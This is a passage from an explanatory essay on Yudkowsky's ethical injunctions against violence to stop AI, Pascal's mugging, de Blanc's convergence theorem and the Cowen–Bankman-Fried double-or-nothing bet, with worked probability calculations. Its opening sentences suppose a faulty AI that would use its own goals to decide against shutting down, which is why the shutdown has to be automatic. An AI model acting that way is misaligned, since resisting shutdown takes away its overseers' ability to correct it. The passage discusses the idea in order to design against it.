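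The shutdown has to be automatic, though. If the faulty version first calculates whether to shut down, it will use its faulty goals and probably decide against it. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't yet know the full mathematics of such a system. A person has no such switch, but they can decide in advance to treat the thought "this murder would save the world" as a sign that their reasoning has gone wrong. They should then stop without checking whether this might be the one genuine case, because they would be checking with the same brain.

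A rule is worthwhile only under the same condition as before. Following it over a million situations means giving up 100 good acts to avoid 9,999 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a good act does less than about a hundred times as much good as a bad one does harm. The advantage of a rule is that people can consider it beforehand, when no particular act tempts them, and can look at what happened to others who thought they had found an exception.

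A rule also changes how other people behave. LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* gives the example of a priest who hears someone confess to planning a murder. Breaking the secrecy of confession to save the victim seems obviously right, but if murderers knew that priests did this, they would not confess, and the priest would have nothing to report. An exception that looks very valuable in a single case may therefore gain nothing as a policy. Similarly, politicians and AI researchers would have good reason to avoid a movement that promised to stay peaceful only until the stakes were high enough.

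Yudkowsky is often credited with advising people to go three-quarters of the way from deontology to utilitarianism and then stop. A natural reading is that consequences should settle most questions, such as where to donate money, while some prohibitions stay fixed. After FTX collapsed, he commented that somebody good at decision theory can get "big old chunks of deontology" out of consequentialism. This suggests that he sees the prohibitions as rules a good enough calculation would support, rather than as a compromise between two moral theories.

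But if consequences justify the rule, larger consequences might justify breaking it. A commenter under Yudkowsky's FTX post wrote that consequentialism plainly implies that the ends justify the means at least sometimes, and that denying this is cognitive dissonance. Another of his readers asked what happens to his prohibitions as the number of lives at stake grows, and doubted that the limits a biased person needs would happen to match the laws and customs of their society.

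Yudkowsky's best answer is that high stakes make the rule more necessary. Much weaker arguments can succeed when the stakes are high, and people are no better at recognising genuine cases. A rule with an exception for high stakes would stop working just when people's calculations are least reliable. Laws and customs may be far from ideal, but the person tempted to commit the crime did not write them to suit the occasion.

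This is a good reason to adopt the rule without exceptions, though it doesn't show that breaking the rule is never for the best. In the example above, the rule forbids 100 acts that would have been for the best, and a consequentialist has to accept that loss. People who think killing is wrong in itself can refuse without estimating any of these numbers.

### Why attacking a company would not stop AI

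*Only law can prevent extinction* gives the newer answer, which doesn't depend on human bias. Yudkowsky argues that unlawful violence would not save the world even if the person committing it had abandoned all morals. He asks how sure you would have to be that your child has terminal cancer before you started killing puppies. No degree of certainty would justify it, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

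He supports this by describing the industry. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Yudkowsky expects that Google would replace him. If a whole company closed, its competitors would hire its researchers and buy the chips it had planned to buy, since Nvidia can already sell more chips than it has. No single researcher holds the missing secret, and if one failed to make the next advance, someone else would make a different one a few months later. A ban would have to work everywhere, because even if datacenters were legal only in Iceland, they could still produce an AI that kills everyone.

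Partial success is therefore worth much less than it is for many other causes. Stopping one coal-fired power plant leaves the world a little cooler than it would have been, but Yudkowsky says that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity. Everyone would die slightly later, and the delay would be less than 5%, because the speed of research isn't proportional to the number of researchers.

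A commenter objected that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas the attacker probably thought that Altman was helping to cause the race to build dangerous AI. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to somebody who wants to end cancer and decides to bomb nuclear power plants. This comparison is fairer. To answer it, Yudkowsky has to show that removing one contributor changes very little, not just say that the target is irrelevant, so his claims about replacement matter a lot.

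Even then, a maximiser may not be satisfied. Yudkowsky concedes that stopping some research would gain a little time, and when the stakes are large enough, a tiny benefit can seem to justify a crime. His answer works against a maximiser only if violence also makes survival less likely. He thinks it does, because attacks frighten the public and politicians, whose support he needs for a law. Suppose that an international ban has a 5% chance of passing and working, and that an attack reduces this to 4.99%. With eight billion lives at stake, that is an expected loss of 800,000. The stakes multiply the harm from an attack as well as the benefit, which a person who considers only its direct effects will miss.

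The same points count against the argument from self-defence. People who accept force against a killer usually do so only if the force is necessary and has a reasonable chance of stopping the killer. An attack that leaves the race going and makes a ban less likely meets neither condition.

Yudkowsky accepts the use of force in some cases. The treaty he wants would put the specialised chips for large AIs in a limited number of datacenters under international supervision. If someone built an unsupervised datacenter and diplomacy failed, he thinks the treaty's members should be willing to destroy it with a conventional airstrike, even in North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He doubts North Korea would use them in response, but does not think the risk should stop the strike. So he lets the size of the stakes justify a dangerous act when he thinks the act would work and the law provides for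 it.

Some critics have called this proposal a disguised incitement to private violence. He replies that state force can at least come from a short list of known sources, under rules that people can learn and obey, such as paying their taxes, to avoid being shot. The commenter who raised self-defence agreed that predictable force is better than vigilantism, but denied that it has to come from a state. The commenter argued that states can be capricious too, and that the English Parliament fought Charles I in the name of norms the king was violating. This is a fair objection to trusting every government, but it offers little support to a lone attacker, who has no public rules for others to learn and obey.

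### Disputed evidence about political violence

Yudkowsky also says that, according to statistics, movements with nonviolent doctrines achieve their aims more often, especially in countries with functioning police. Several commenters disputed this. One argued that successful violent movements hide or justify their violence when they write the history, while governments have an interest in telling discontented people that violence fails. The American revolutionaries and the founders of the Soviet Union both took power by force. The same commenter mentioned the Weathermen, an American militant group, some of whose members later got university posts. Others replied that a member's later career doesn't show that the group achieved its aims, and that the older revolutions aren't counterexamples because they don't meet Yudkowsky's condition about functioning police.

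Another commenter had reviewed the research on protests a few months earlier. They were 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, and they put the chance that violent ones backfire at 40%. This leaves a 20% chance that violent protests work, so if a success would help as much as a backfire would hurt, violent protests do more harm than good on average. The first commenter thought the studies had a basic flaw, because they measure how people react to groups that others call violent, but a successful violent group may frighten people out of calling it that. Researchers might also be reluctant to publish a paper saying that violence works.

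These doubts are reasonable, and the general claim that violence fails is less secure than Yudkowsky makes it sound. But the counterexamples are mostly organised movements that wanted to take over a single country. As the commenter with the review pointed out, the attack on Altman's home was much more like a protest than an uprising. Nobody in the discussion gave an example of one person's attack stopping a technology that many companies in several countries were competing to build. Even the commenter who defended the record of violent uprisings saw a good argument against them: they give power to whoever is best at violence, who may want a very different world.

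Yudkowsky also cites his opponents' behaviour as evidence that violence would not slow AI down. Some supporters of faster AI development have taunted people who fear extinction for not being violent. He says that if these supporters thought violence would work, they would be afraid of it and keep quiet. Their taunts are evidence only of what they expect, and they could be mistaken, but this should worry anybody tempted to prove them wrong by attacking someone.

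Other critics say that warning people about extinction is dangerous because sooner or later an unstable person will act on it. These critics don't assume that violence would be rational, so neither of Yudkowsky's answers to the maximiser addresses their objection. He replies that leaders should ask their followers to behave, and do, but can't succeed every time because some people are mentally ill. In his view, a society that avoided discussing anything a madman might react to would be unable to respond to serious dangers. He adds that keeping quiet about AI for this reason "fails cost/benefit analysis".

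## Pascal's mugging: a stranger who promises or threatens something vast

Yudkowsky tells people to distrust a calculation that recommends a crime, because people leave out consequences and misjudge their own motives. But he also described a case where expected-utility reasoning seems to fail even for an agent with neither fault. In his *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger says that our world is a computer simulation and that he has magic powers from outside it. He threatens to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people unless he is given five dollars. This number (also written 3^^^^3) is far larger than the number of atoms in the known universe. Almost nobody would believe him. But an agent that maximises expected utility and counts every death equally multiplies the number of deaths by the probability that he is telling the truth. The product is still enormous, so the agent pays.

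Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than hand over the money, but he had no solution. He was mainly worried about AI. A person would laugh at the stranger and walk on, but a program that acts on expected utilities has no separate common sense to check the answer. If a philosopher made the threat to such a program as a joke, the program might neglect everyone on Earth for a tiny chance of saving the simulated people.

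### Bostrom's mugger

*Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), retells the case as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, many times over tomorrow if he hands over his wallet now. Pascal puts the chance of getting 100 livres back at about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of getting 20,000 much lower, since he doubts the man has that much money.

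The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can give Pascal any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks two happy days are exactly twice as good as one, however many he already has, and he is not averse to risk. He gives a probability of one in a quadrillion to the powers, and one in 10 quadrillion to the mugger having them and also keeping his word. The sum is then:

- Cost: 10 livres, which Pascal values at one happy day, or 1 Util
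- Probability of payment: 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶
- Promised reward: 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸ Utils
- Expected gain: 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 Utils, or 99 after subtracting the wallet

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Pascal's mistake may be that he names one probability for any promise, "however extravagantly generous", before he hears how large the promise is. The mugger can then choose a number large enough to outweigh it. When the offer was in livres, Pascal lowered the probability as the sum rose, and Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, remarks that the mugger never objects to that reasoning. If Pascal gave 10¹⁸ days a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and reduced it in proportion for larger promises, the expected gain would always be 1 Util, just enough to offset the loss of the wallet. If the probability fell any faster, he would have a reason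 to refuse every large offer.

People who have firmly decided never to give in to blackmail can ignore the threat from Yudkowsky's stranger without estimating its probability. That policy doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger because, as *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* explains, he offers a trade that would benefit both sides instead of making a threat. A person who accepts good trades still has to decide whether to believe him.

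### How the mugging differs from Pascal's wager

Pascal's own argument was about belief in God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, he apparently made four such arguments in one section of his *Pensées*, and people usually mean the third. The lecture notes *Pascal’s Wager* (2011) set it out in a form they take from the philosopher Alan Hájek:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
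|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Infinite utility | Finite utility |
| Wager against God | Finite utility | Finite utility |

Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity. Wagering for God therefore has a higher expected utility than wagering against, however unlikely God is to exist. Pascal writes in *The Wager* that when the gain is infinite and the stake is finite, "there is no time to hesitate".

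Infinity also makes Pascal's wager easier to resist. Someone who tosses a coin and believes in God only if it lands heads has half the chance of an infinite reward, but half of infinity is still infinity, so their expected reward is as large as a firm believer's. There could also be a god who rewards only atheists, or a rival god who punishes Christians. *Where Does Pascal’s Wager Fail?* calls this the many-gods argument. Once several options have infinite expected utility, the calculation no longer favours any of them.

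The mugging avoids this problem because its numbers are finite, so halving the probability of a payoff halves its expected value. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal tries to blame his doubts on infinity, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are finite.

### A short description of an enormous number

The stranger's number comes from up-arrow notation, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised. One arrow means exponentiation, and each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

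- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high
- 3↑↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3). To reach it, start with 3, replace it with a tower of threes that high, and repeat this about 3↑↑↑3 times

A short computer program can calculate any of these numbers, given enough time and memory. This matters because Yudkowsky's imagined AI assigns probabilities using Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. A claim's prior, meaning its probability before the evidence at hand is considered, halves with every bit in the shortest program that describes it. A claim that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million.

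Suppose that describing the stranger, his powers and the world he comes from takes 1,000 bits when he threatens 3↑↑3 people. (The real length is unknown.) The prior is then about 10⁻³⁰¹ and the expected number of deaths is below 10⁻²⁸⁸, so the AI can ignore him. If he adds one arrow and this takes another 10 bits, the prior becomes about a thousand times smaller, but the number of people grows from under eight trillion to 3↑↑↑3. Dividing that by 2¹⁰¹⁰ removes about 304 digits from a number with far more digits than anyone could write down.

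Most large numbers don't cause this trouble. A claim that takes more than 332 bits to describe has a prior below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is enough to cancel a promise to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. To cancel a googolplex (10 raised to the power of a googol), the claim would have to take more than a googol bits. Yudkowsky therefore complained that Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days were too few, since he would happily give a random stranger's magic powers a probability below 10⁻¹⁸. That justifies refusing the final offer in the dialogue, but Bostrom's mugger claims that he can provide any finite amount, so he could have named a larger one.

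An AI could also treat a claim as less likely if computing what it describes would take a lot of time or memory. Yudkowsky considered this penalty in 2007 and called it a hack. It would make the real universe seem less likely because the universe takes so much computation. He asked whether he should then believe that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory to compute.

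### De Blanc's theorem

An agent that reasons like this has a worse problem than losing five dollars, because it can think of such possibilities without anyone threatening it. It might consider some chance that scratching its nose will decide the fate of 3↑↑4 people, and a smaller chance that it will decide the fate of 3↑↑5. If utilities grow faster than probabilities shrink, each less likely possibility can add more to the expected utility than the last, and the sum never converges.

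The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a precise version of this. In his model, an agent gives an unknown environment a number and receives another number, to which it attaches a utility. He assumes that:

- The agent has tried only finitely many inputs, and its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
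- Each of these functions has a probability above zero. The probabilities can shrink along a numbered list of all programs, but they must stay above some positive floor that a computer could calculate.
- Utility has no bound, and its size is never below that of some computable function that also has no bound.

The expected utility of any untried input is then undefined.

To prove it, de Blanc considers the largest number that any of the first *x* programs on the list returns for the untried input. As *x* increases, this maximum exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each maximum, he constructs a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has seen but leads to an outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value. The lower bound on the hypotheses' probabilities is computable, so infinitely often the utility is large enough to offset even the smallest probability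 allowed. Infinitely many of these hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1, positive or negative, to the expected-utility sum. An infinite sum converges only if its terms approach zero, so this sum doesn't converge.

The agent cannot rank paying the stranger against refusing, because neither option has an expected utility. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) gives the result for an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly, though de Blanc admits that this version needs "maybe one not-so-plausible assumption". Making the sums converge requires dropping at least one of the listed assumptions, most obviously unbounded utility or the lower bound on the probabilities.

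### Three replies

Bounding utility is the simplest way to avoid the mugging. The agent can then turn down a stranger whose claim is sufficiently unlikely, whatever number he names, just as a rescuer with bounded utility can turn down a 1% chance of saving any number of lives. Bounding utility also makes de Blanc's sums converge, since he shows that a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities in his model exactly when it is bounded. But once the agent is close to the bound, it hardly cares whether it saves 3↑↑↑3 people or a thousand times as many.

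Some people would keep the utilities and change how the agent treats very small probabilities. In *Bounding the Long Tail* (undated preprint), Razdan proposes that an AI ignore any hypothesis less likely than a complete failure of its own reasoning. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (2025) finds comparatively little discussion of where to set such a threshold. Russell continues Bostrom's story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), where a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

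The reply that Yudkowsky took most seriously changes the prior instead. He credits it to the economist Robin Hanson and calls it a leverage penalty. In a world with N people, only a handful can each be in a position to decide what happens to all the others, so a person picked at random has roughly a 1/N chance of being one of them. When the stranger says you can save N people, you should therefore start with a probability of about 1/N that he is right. If he adds another arrow, the probability falls as fast as the promise grows.

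This penalty makes it improbable that you, out of everyone in a large universe, have been given the deciding choice. The galaxies can still be real, because the penalty doesn't make a large universe improbable. Hanson's argument is about affecting other people, so it does not obviously cover Bostrom's mugger, who promises extra days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky also states the argument in terms of points in a network of causes and effects. That version might cover Pascal too, since very few moments in an immensely long life could decide how long the rest of it lasts.

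The leverage penalty is not enough by itself. If the probability is exactly 1/N, paying five dollars saves one life on average, which is a bargain. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), the customer asks the mugger to save only 3↑↑↑3/500 people for a penny. Under the penalty, this is 500 times as probable, so the penny also buys one expected life. The sum over all possible promises would still diverge, because every promise would contribute about one life. Yudkowsky therefore keeps the penalty for long descriptions as well. That makes the total converge, and for our 1,010-bit story it reduces the expected benefit to about 10⁻³⁰⁴ lives.

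People often reply to the mugging that the stranger's claim is no more likely than its opposite, for example that he will kill the people only if you do pay. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* wrote that typing QWERTYUIOP might also cause untold suffering outside the simulation, but nobody avoids typing it, because nothing suggests that not typing it is safer. Another commenter answered that the stranger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance.

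Yudkowsky doesn't think the two possibilities can cancel out, because their probabilities would have to match almost perfectly. Suppose there is a 10⁻³⁰ chance that the stranger will do what he says, and the chance of the reverse is smaller by one part in a million. The difference is only 10⁻³⁶, but multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 it outweighs everything else the agent cares about. Even if the prior probabilities were exactly equal, hearing him say "save" instead of "kill" would make them slightly unequal.

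This answer is right about the arithmetic, but it does not show that the agent should pay. A being with such powers might be testing people for gullibility, and nobody can judge differences of one part in a million in how likely its possible motives are. An agent with unbounded utility would still have to act on its guess about those motives, and would risk everything on it.

### An agent that no evidence can convince

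If near-cancellation isn't enough, the probability has to be extremely small, and *Pascal's Muggle* shows the problem this creates. ("Muggle" is the Harry Potter word for a person without magic.) The mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. You refuse because you assign this a prior probability of one in a googolplex. He then tears open the sky, which fills with blue fire and a giant image of him at a keyboard, while people scream in the street. You still refuse, because even this isn't enough evidence to overcome such a small prior.

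A likelihood ratio measures how strong evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. To bring an improbable claim up to even odds, the evidence has to be about as strong as the claim is unlikely:

| Claim | Prior probability | Likelihood ratio needed | Available to a person? |
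|---|---|---|---|
| A coin will land in one particular sequence over 100 flips | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 10³⁰ to 1 | Yes, by watching the flips |
| We are among the humans on whom 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life depend | about 10⁻⁶⁸ | about 10⁶⁸ to 1 | Yes, on Yudkowsky's account |
| You can save a googolplex people | 1 in a googolplex | a googolplex to 1 | No |

The coin example shows that people routinely overcome tiny priors. In the second row, Yudkowsky supposes that life on Earth could one day fill the reachable universe. If it does, hardly any of the beings who ever live will be early humans, but you can tell that you are one by looking around a room, provided few other beings have the same experiences.

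The googolplex is different because no human experience can be evidence that strong. Yudkowsky puts the absolute limit for a century of sensory data at 10^(10²⁶) to 1. Long before the evidence could reach a googolplex to 1, a more likely explanation is that your neurons have rearranged themselves by chance and produced a hallucination. So a probability of one in a googolplex is practically the same as zero.

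This would also affect science. In the same essay, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. Her colleague works out that if the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. That would give people alive today enormous leverage, so he concludes the equations must be false.

Yudkowsky then found that the penalty might still produce sensible behaviour. Suppose the sky is a billion times more likely to open if the mugger is honest. With 3↑↑↑3 lives on offer, seeing it open raises the probability that he is honest from 1 in 3↑↑↑3 to a billion in 3↑↑↑3, which is still practically zero. Multiplying that by the number of lives gives an expected benefit of a billion lives, so you pay. The size of the promise cancels out, so the amount you would pay depends on the strength of the evidence. But you would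 pay while insisting that the mugger was almost certainly lying, which Yudkowsky thought seemed "overly clever".

He says he himself would react differently. If the sky opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong, pay the five dollars and listen carefully. Someone with well-calibrated beliefs should almost never see evidence favoring a claim by 10¹⁰ to 1 after giving that claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If they do, they should check whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether they had any good reason to choose 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

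The mugger has a good answer to this. Suppose you give the sky a 10⁻²⁰ chance of opening, and would give his story a 1% chance of being true if the sky did open. Your probability for the story today must then be at least 10⁻²⁰ × 0.01 = 10⁻²², vastly more than 1 in 3↑↑↑3, so you should pay him now. Yudkowsky still refuses, and admits that this is incoherent. But he says that a mind with limited computing power can't work out everything its beliefs imply, and may discover that a prior was wrong only when it sees the evidence. The mugger therefore has to show him the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it.

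That seems a reasonable way for a person to behave. As a rule for an AI it is incomplete, as Yudkowsky concedes, because it does not specify when to update a prior and when to throw it out. Choosing a probability to keep a sum from diverging is also awkward, because probabilities are meant to reflect what the world is like. Yudkowsky tried to imagine a world that would fit both penalties, in which each universe has a limited amount of reality to divide among everything in it. He called this reality "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name to remind himself that he was confused.

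He ended up combining the leverage and complexity penalties and adding some way for an AI to reconsider its priors after a shock. This was his best idea, though he called it "recent and weak even by my standards". He first described the problem as semi-open, then corrected this to wide-open.

### Why he does not put extinction from AI in this category

People now use "Pascal's mugging" for almost any appeal that mentions enormous stakes, which made Yudkowsky regret inventing the term. He had already objected to this habit in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). One of his examples is cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. A supporter says that it could give people a thousand more years of life. A critic replies that a payoff this large would justify cryonics even if the probability were tiny, and then assumes the probability is tiny without looking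 at any evidence. But a large payoff doesn't make an event unlikely. Yudkowsky thinks Pascal's wager fails because the probability is minute and equally minute probabilities favour the opposite choice.

He says the same about threats to humanity's survival, including AI. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he rejects planning around tiny probabilities of huge impacts and says that anyone who builds their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a vast payoff is almost certainly doomed in practice. If something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, he expects there to be something else to work on that has a larger chance.

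His main example is a conversation from the early days of nuclear physics. Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction seriously. Fermi called it remote, and when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by that, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if they might die of it.

Yudkowsky thinks Fermi's mistake was the number he gave, although the story seems to support multiplying a low probability by a high impact. As far as he knows, no physical fact made a chain reaction unlikely, and ruling one out would have taken a new discovery. He suspects Fermi would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, if he had expected Rabi's answer. People who refuse to act on tiny probabilities therefore have to be equally strict about arguments that a probability is tiny, or they can dismiss any danger they like.

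The chance that a single donation makes the difference can still be tiny. If a billion-dollar project has a 10% chance of preventing extinction, each dollar buys, on average, a one in ten billion chance of doing so. Yudkowsky doesn't call this Pascalian, because the project as a whole has a good chance of working. The stakes are also too small to cause the mathematical trouble, which he doesn't see with numbers around 10⁸⁰.

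*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* tests this position with a mugger who has no magic. In a pub, he asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, arguing from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it. Yudkowsky would answer that there are much better ways to help the future than buying this man a drink. That justifies refusing the mugger, but an expected-utility maximiser would then have to spend the money on one of those better ways.

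Yudkowsky's later pessimism makes his position harder to hold, because survival, unlike the danger, may be a remote possibility in his view. In 2013 he wrote that the reasoning would be Pascalian if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone cited the large payoff to end the discussion. By 2022 he put humanity's chance of survival at roughly zero, and if every route to survival is that unlikely, there is no more likely one to choose instead. A 0.1% chance would be ten times the 1 in 10,000 that he called hopeless in practice, but a chance of one in a million would be a hundredth of that figure.

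## Betting the world at slightly better than even odds

Pascal's mugger relies on a probability too small for anyone to check. Someone who maximises expected value can get into similar trouble at slightly better than even odds, if somebody keeps offering the same bet.

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2022) interviewed the founder of FTX, then a billionaire planning to give away most of his money. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite, a utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness. Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, judging a gamble by its expected value alone, however widely its outcomes vary. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything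 disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried had two caveats. He assumed that the two Earths could not interact, because otherwise people from the first might eventually have settled the second anyway, and creating it would not double the value. He also asked how anyone could know that the game worked this way. He then set both aside and accepted the pure hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated play would lead him into nonexistence, he answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence", and he never named a round at which he would stop.

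Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so after n rounds the expected value is 1.02ⁿ. The chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Expected number of Earths | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13% | 8 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 14 | 1.32 | 0.008% | 16,384 |
| 100 | 7.24 | about 6 × 10⁻³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

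No single round has a tiny chance of success, but the chance of surviving every round soon becomes tiny. By the fourteenth round it is below the 1 in 10,000 chance that Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build their life around.

The player also has no best plan. Ten rounds are better than nine in expectation, eleven are better than ten, and so on. But a player who never stops will destroy the world with probability 1, which is the worst plan. A player who has survived ten rounds faces the same offer again, with the same 2% expected gain and much more to lose. Bankman-Fried could promise himself to stop after three rounds, but a risk-neutral player would have no reason to keep that promise.

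### A ticket worth any price

Cowen was alluding to the St Petersburg paradox, a problem that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. Its name comes from the city whose academy published a solution by his cousin Daniel in 1738. A banker tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays one ducat if this happens on the first toss, two if it happens on the second, four on the third, and twice as much for each further toss. The first heads comes on toss k with probability 1/2ᵏ and pays 2ᵏ⁻¹ ducats, so every possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected payment:

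(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 4) + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

The sum grows without limit. Someone who values the ticket at its expected payment should therefore be willing to buy it at any finite price, even though half of all tickets pay one ducat and fewer than 1% pay more than a hundred.

Bankman-Fried told Cowen that the mathematics of expected value works nicely "as long as all the numbers are finite", and that he found infinite utility confusing. But even when every prize is finite, as in the St Petersburg game, the expected value can be infinite, because the prizes weighted by their probabilities add up to an infinite sum.

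Daniel Bernoulli's solution was that a ducat matters less to a person the more ducats they already have. He assumed that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to the person's wealth, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. For somebody who owns nothing else, the ticket's expected utility in base-2 logarithms is (1/2 × 0) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/8 × 2) + …, which adds up to 1. That is the logarithm of two ducats, so the ticket is worth two ducats to them. Bernoulli calculated that it would be worth about three to somebody with ten ducats and about six to somebody with a thousand.

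In 1934 the Viennese mathematician Karl Menger showed that this solves only the original game. Suppose the banker pays 4 ducats for heads on the first toss, 16 on the second, 256 on the third and 65,536 on the fourth, squaring the prize each time. The base-2 logarithms of these prizes are 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each logarithm times its probability adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite again.

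The same trick gives the game infinite expected utility under any utility function without an upper limit, because for each toss k the banker can find a prize with a utility of at least 2ᵏ. If utility has an upper limit, the game's expected utility can't exceed it, whatever prizes the banker chooses. An unbounded utility function that rises more and more slowly makes expected utility finite in some versions of the game, but not in all of them.

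No real banker could pay the largest prizes in the original game. If he has 2³⁰ ducats, a little over a billion, and hands over all of it when the prize exceeds that, the expected payment is only 16 ducats. This is a good reason not to pay much for a real ticket, but it doesn't show whether someone's preferences make sense, because they can still ask what they would choose if the banker did have the money.

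### Doubling the world and doubling its value

Bernoulli's idea also suggests an obvious defence against Cowen. A second Earth may be less valuable than the first, even setting aside Bankman-Fried's worry about settlers. Without the first Earth there would be no people, music or science, while a second would add more of them.

Bernoulli's formula would be too cautious here. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a person whose utility was the logarithm of the number of Earths would refuse even a one in a trillion chance of destruction, whatever the prize. Suppose instead that v Earths have a utility of log₂(1 + v). No Earths are then worth 0, one is worth 1 and two are worth about 1.585. Cowen's bet has an expected utility of 0.51 × 1.585, or about 0.81, which is less than the 1 this person already has, so they would decline it.

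Cowen could get around this by offering three Earths instead of two. Three are worth log₂(4) = 2, so the bet is now worth 1.02. In the following rounds he could offer 15 Earths, then 255, then 65,535, which makes this Menger's game with Earths instead of ducats. Utility doubles every time, so the player takes the same risks as Bankman-Fried. After ten rounds, the chance that anything is left is still 0.12%.

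He could cover every such case by describing the prize in units of utility. Heads then brings whatever outcome the player considers twice as good as the present world, counting destruction as zero. The player can no longer use diminishing returns as an excuse, having already allowed for them when deciding what would be twice as good.

A defender of expected utility can answer that people who refuse the bet are imagining the wrong prize. They picture a second planet, or everyone being somewhat happier, and neither may be close to twice as good as everything humanity has and might still achieve. The prize would have to be so good that the player would really accept a 50% risk of losing the world for it. Few people can imagine such a prize once, let alone ten times in a row, so their horror at the bet may be weak evidence that taking it is a mistake.

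This defence works because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from a person's own choices between gambles. One outcome is twice as good as another only if the person is indifferent between getting the lesser one for certain and taking a gamble with a 50% chance of the greater one and a 50% chance of nothing. For someone who would refuse Cowen's bet whatever the prize, no possible outcome is twice as good as the present world, so nobody can offer them the bet.

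But this is a problem for a Benthamite. Bankman-Fried wanted to maximise total happiness, with each happy person counting as much as the last. If he values each extra world less than the one before, his utility function can make him cautious, but he is no longer risk-neutral about welfare.

As with the rescuer who gambled on saving 1,000 lives, a bound on utility doesn't guarantee caution. If destruction has utility 0 and the best possible world has utility 1, a person who puts the present world above 0.51 will refuse the bet whatever the prize. But someone who puts it at 0.1 will accept doublings to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 before stopping, with only a 13% chance of reaching 0.8.

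The bet can even be the safer choice if the world is already in danger. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving the century, and heads would make its survival certain. Playing once raises the chance of survival from 10% to 51%, and playing again would lower it. Cowen asked Bankman-Fried to hold complications like this constant, and his question is about a world with no danger to escape.

### Staking a fiftieth

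A more familiar way for gamblers to avoid ruin is to bet only part of their money. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet, that fraction is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. At Cowen's odds, it is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2% of the gambler's current wealth each round.

If a gambler stakes a fraction f, a win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because wealth multiplies from round to round, its logarithm adds up, and over many rounds the average change in the logarithm settles close to

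0.51 × ln(1 + f) + 0.49 × ln(1 − f)

This is largest when 0.51/(1 + f) equals 0.49/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.02. Here is what happens to a gambler who starts with $1 and plays 1,000 rounds, where the median is the result that half of all gamblers fall below:

| Share staked each round | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.49 | $1.22 |
| 4% | $2.22 | $1.00 |
| 10% | $7.37 | $0.05 |
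| 100% | about $398 million | $0 |

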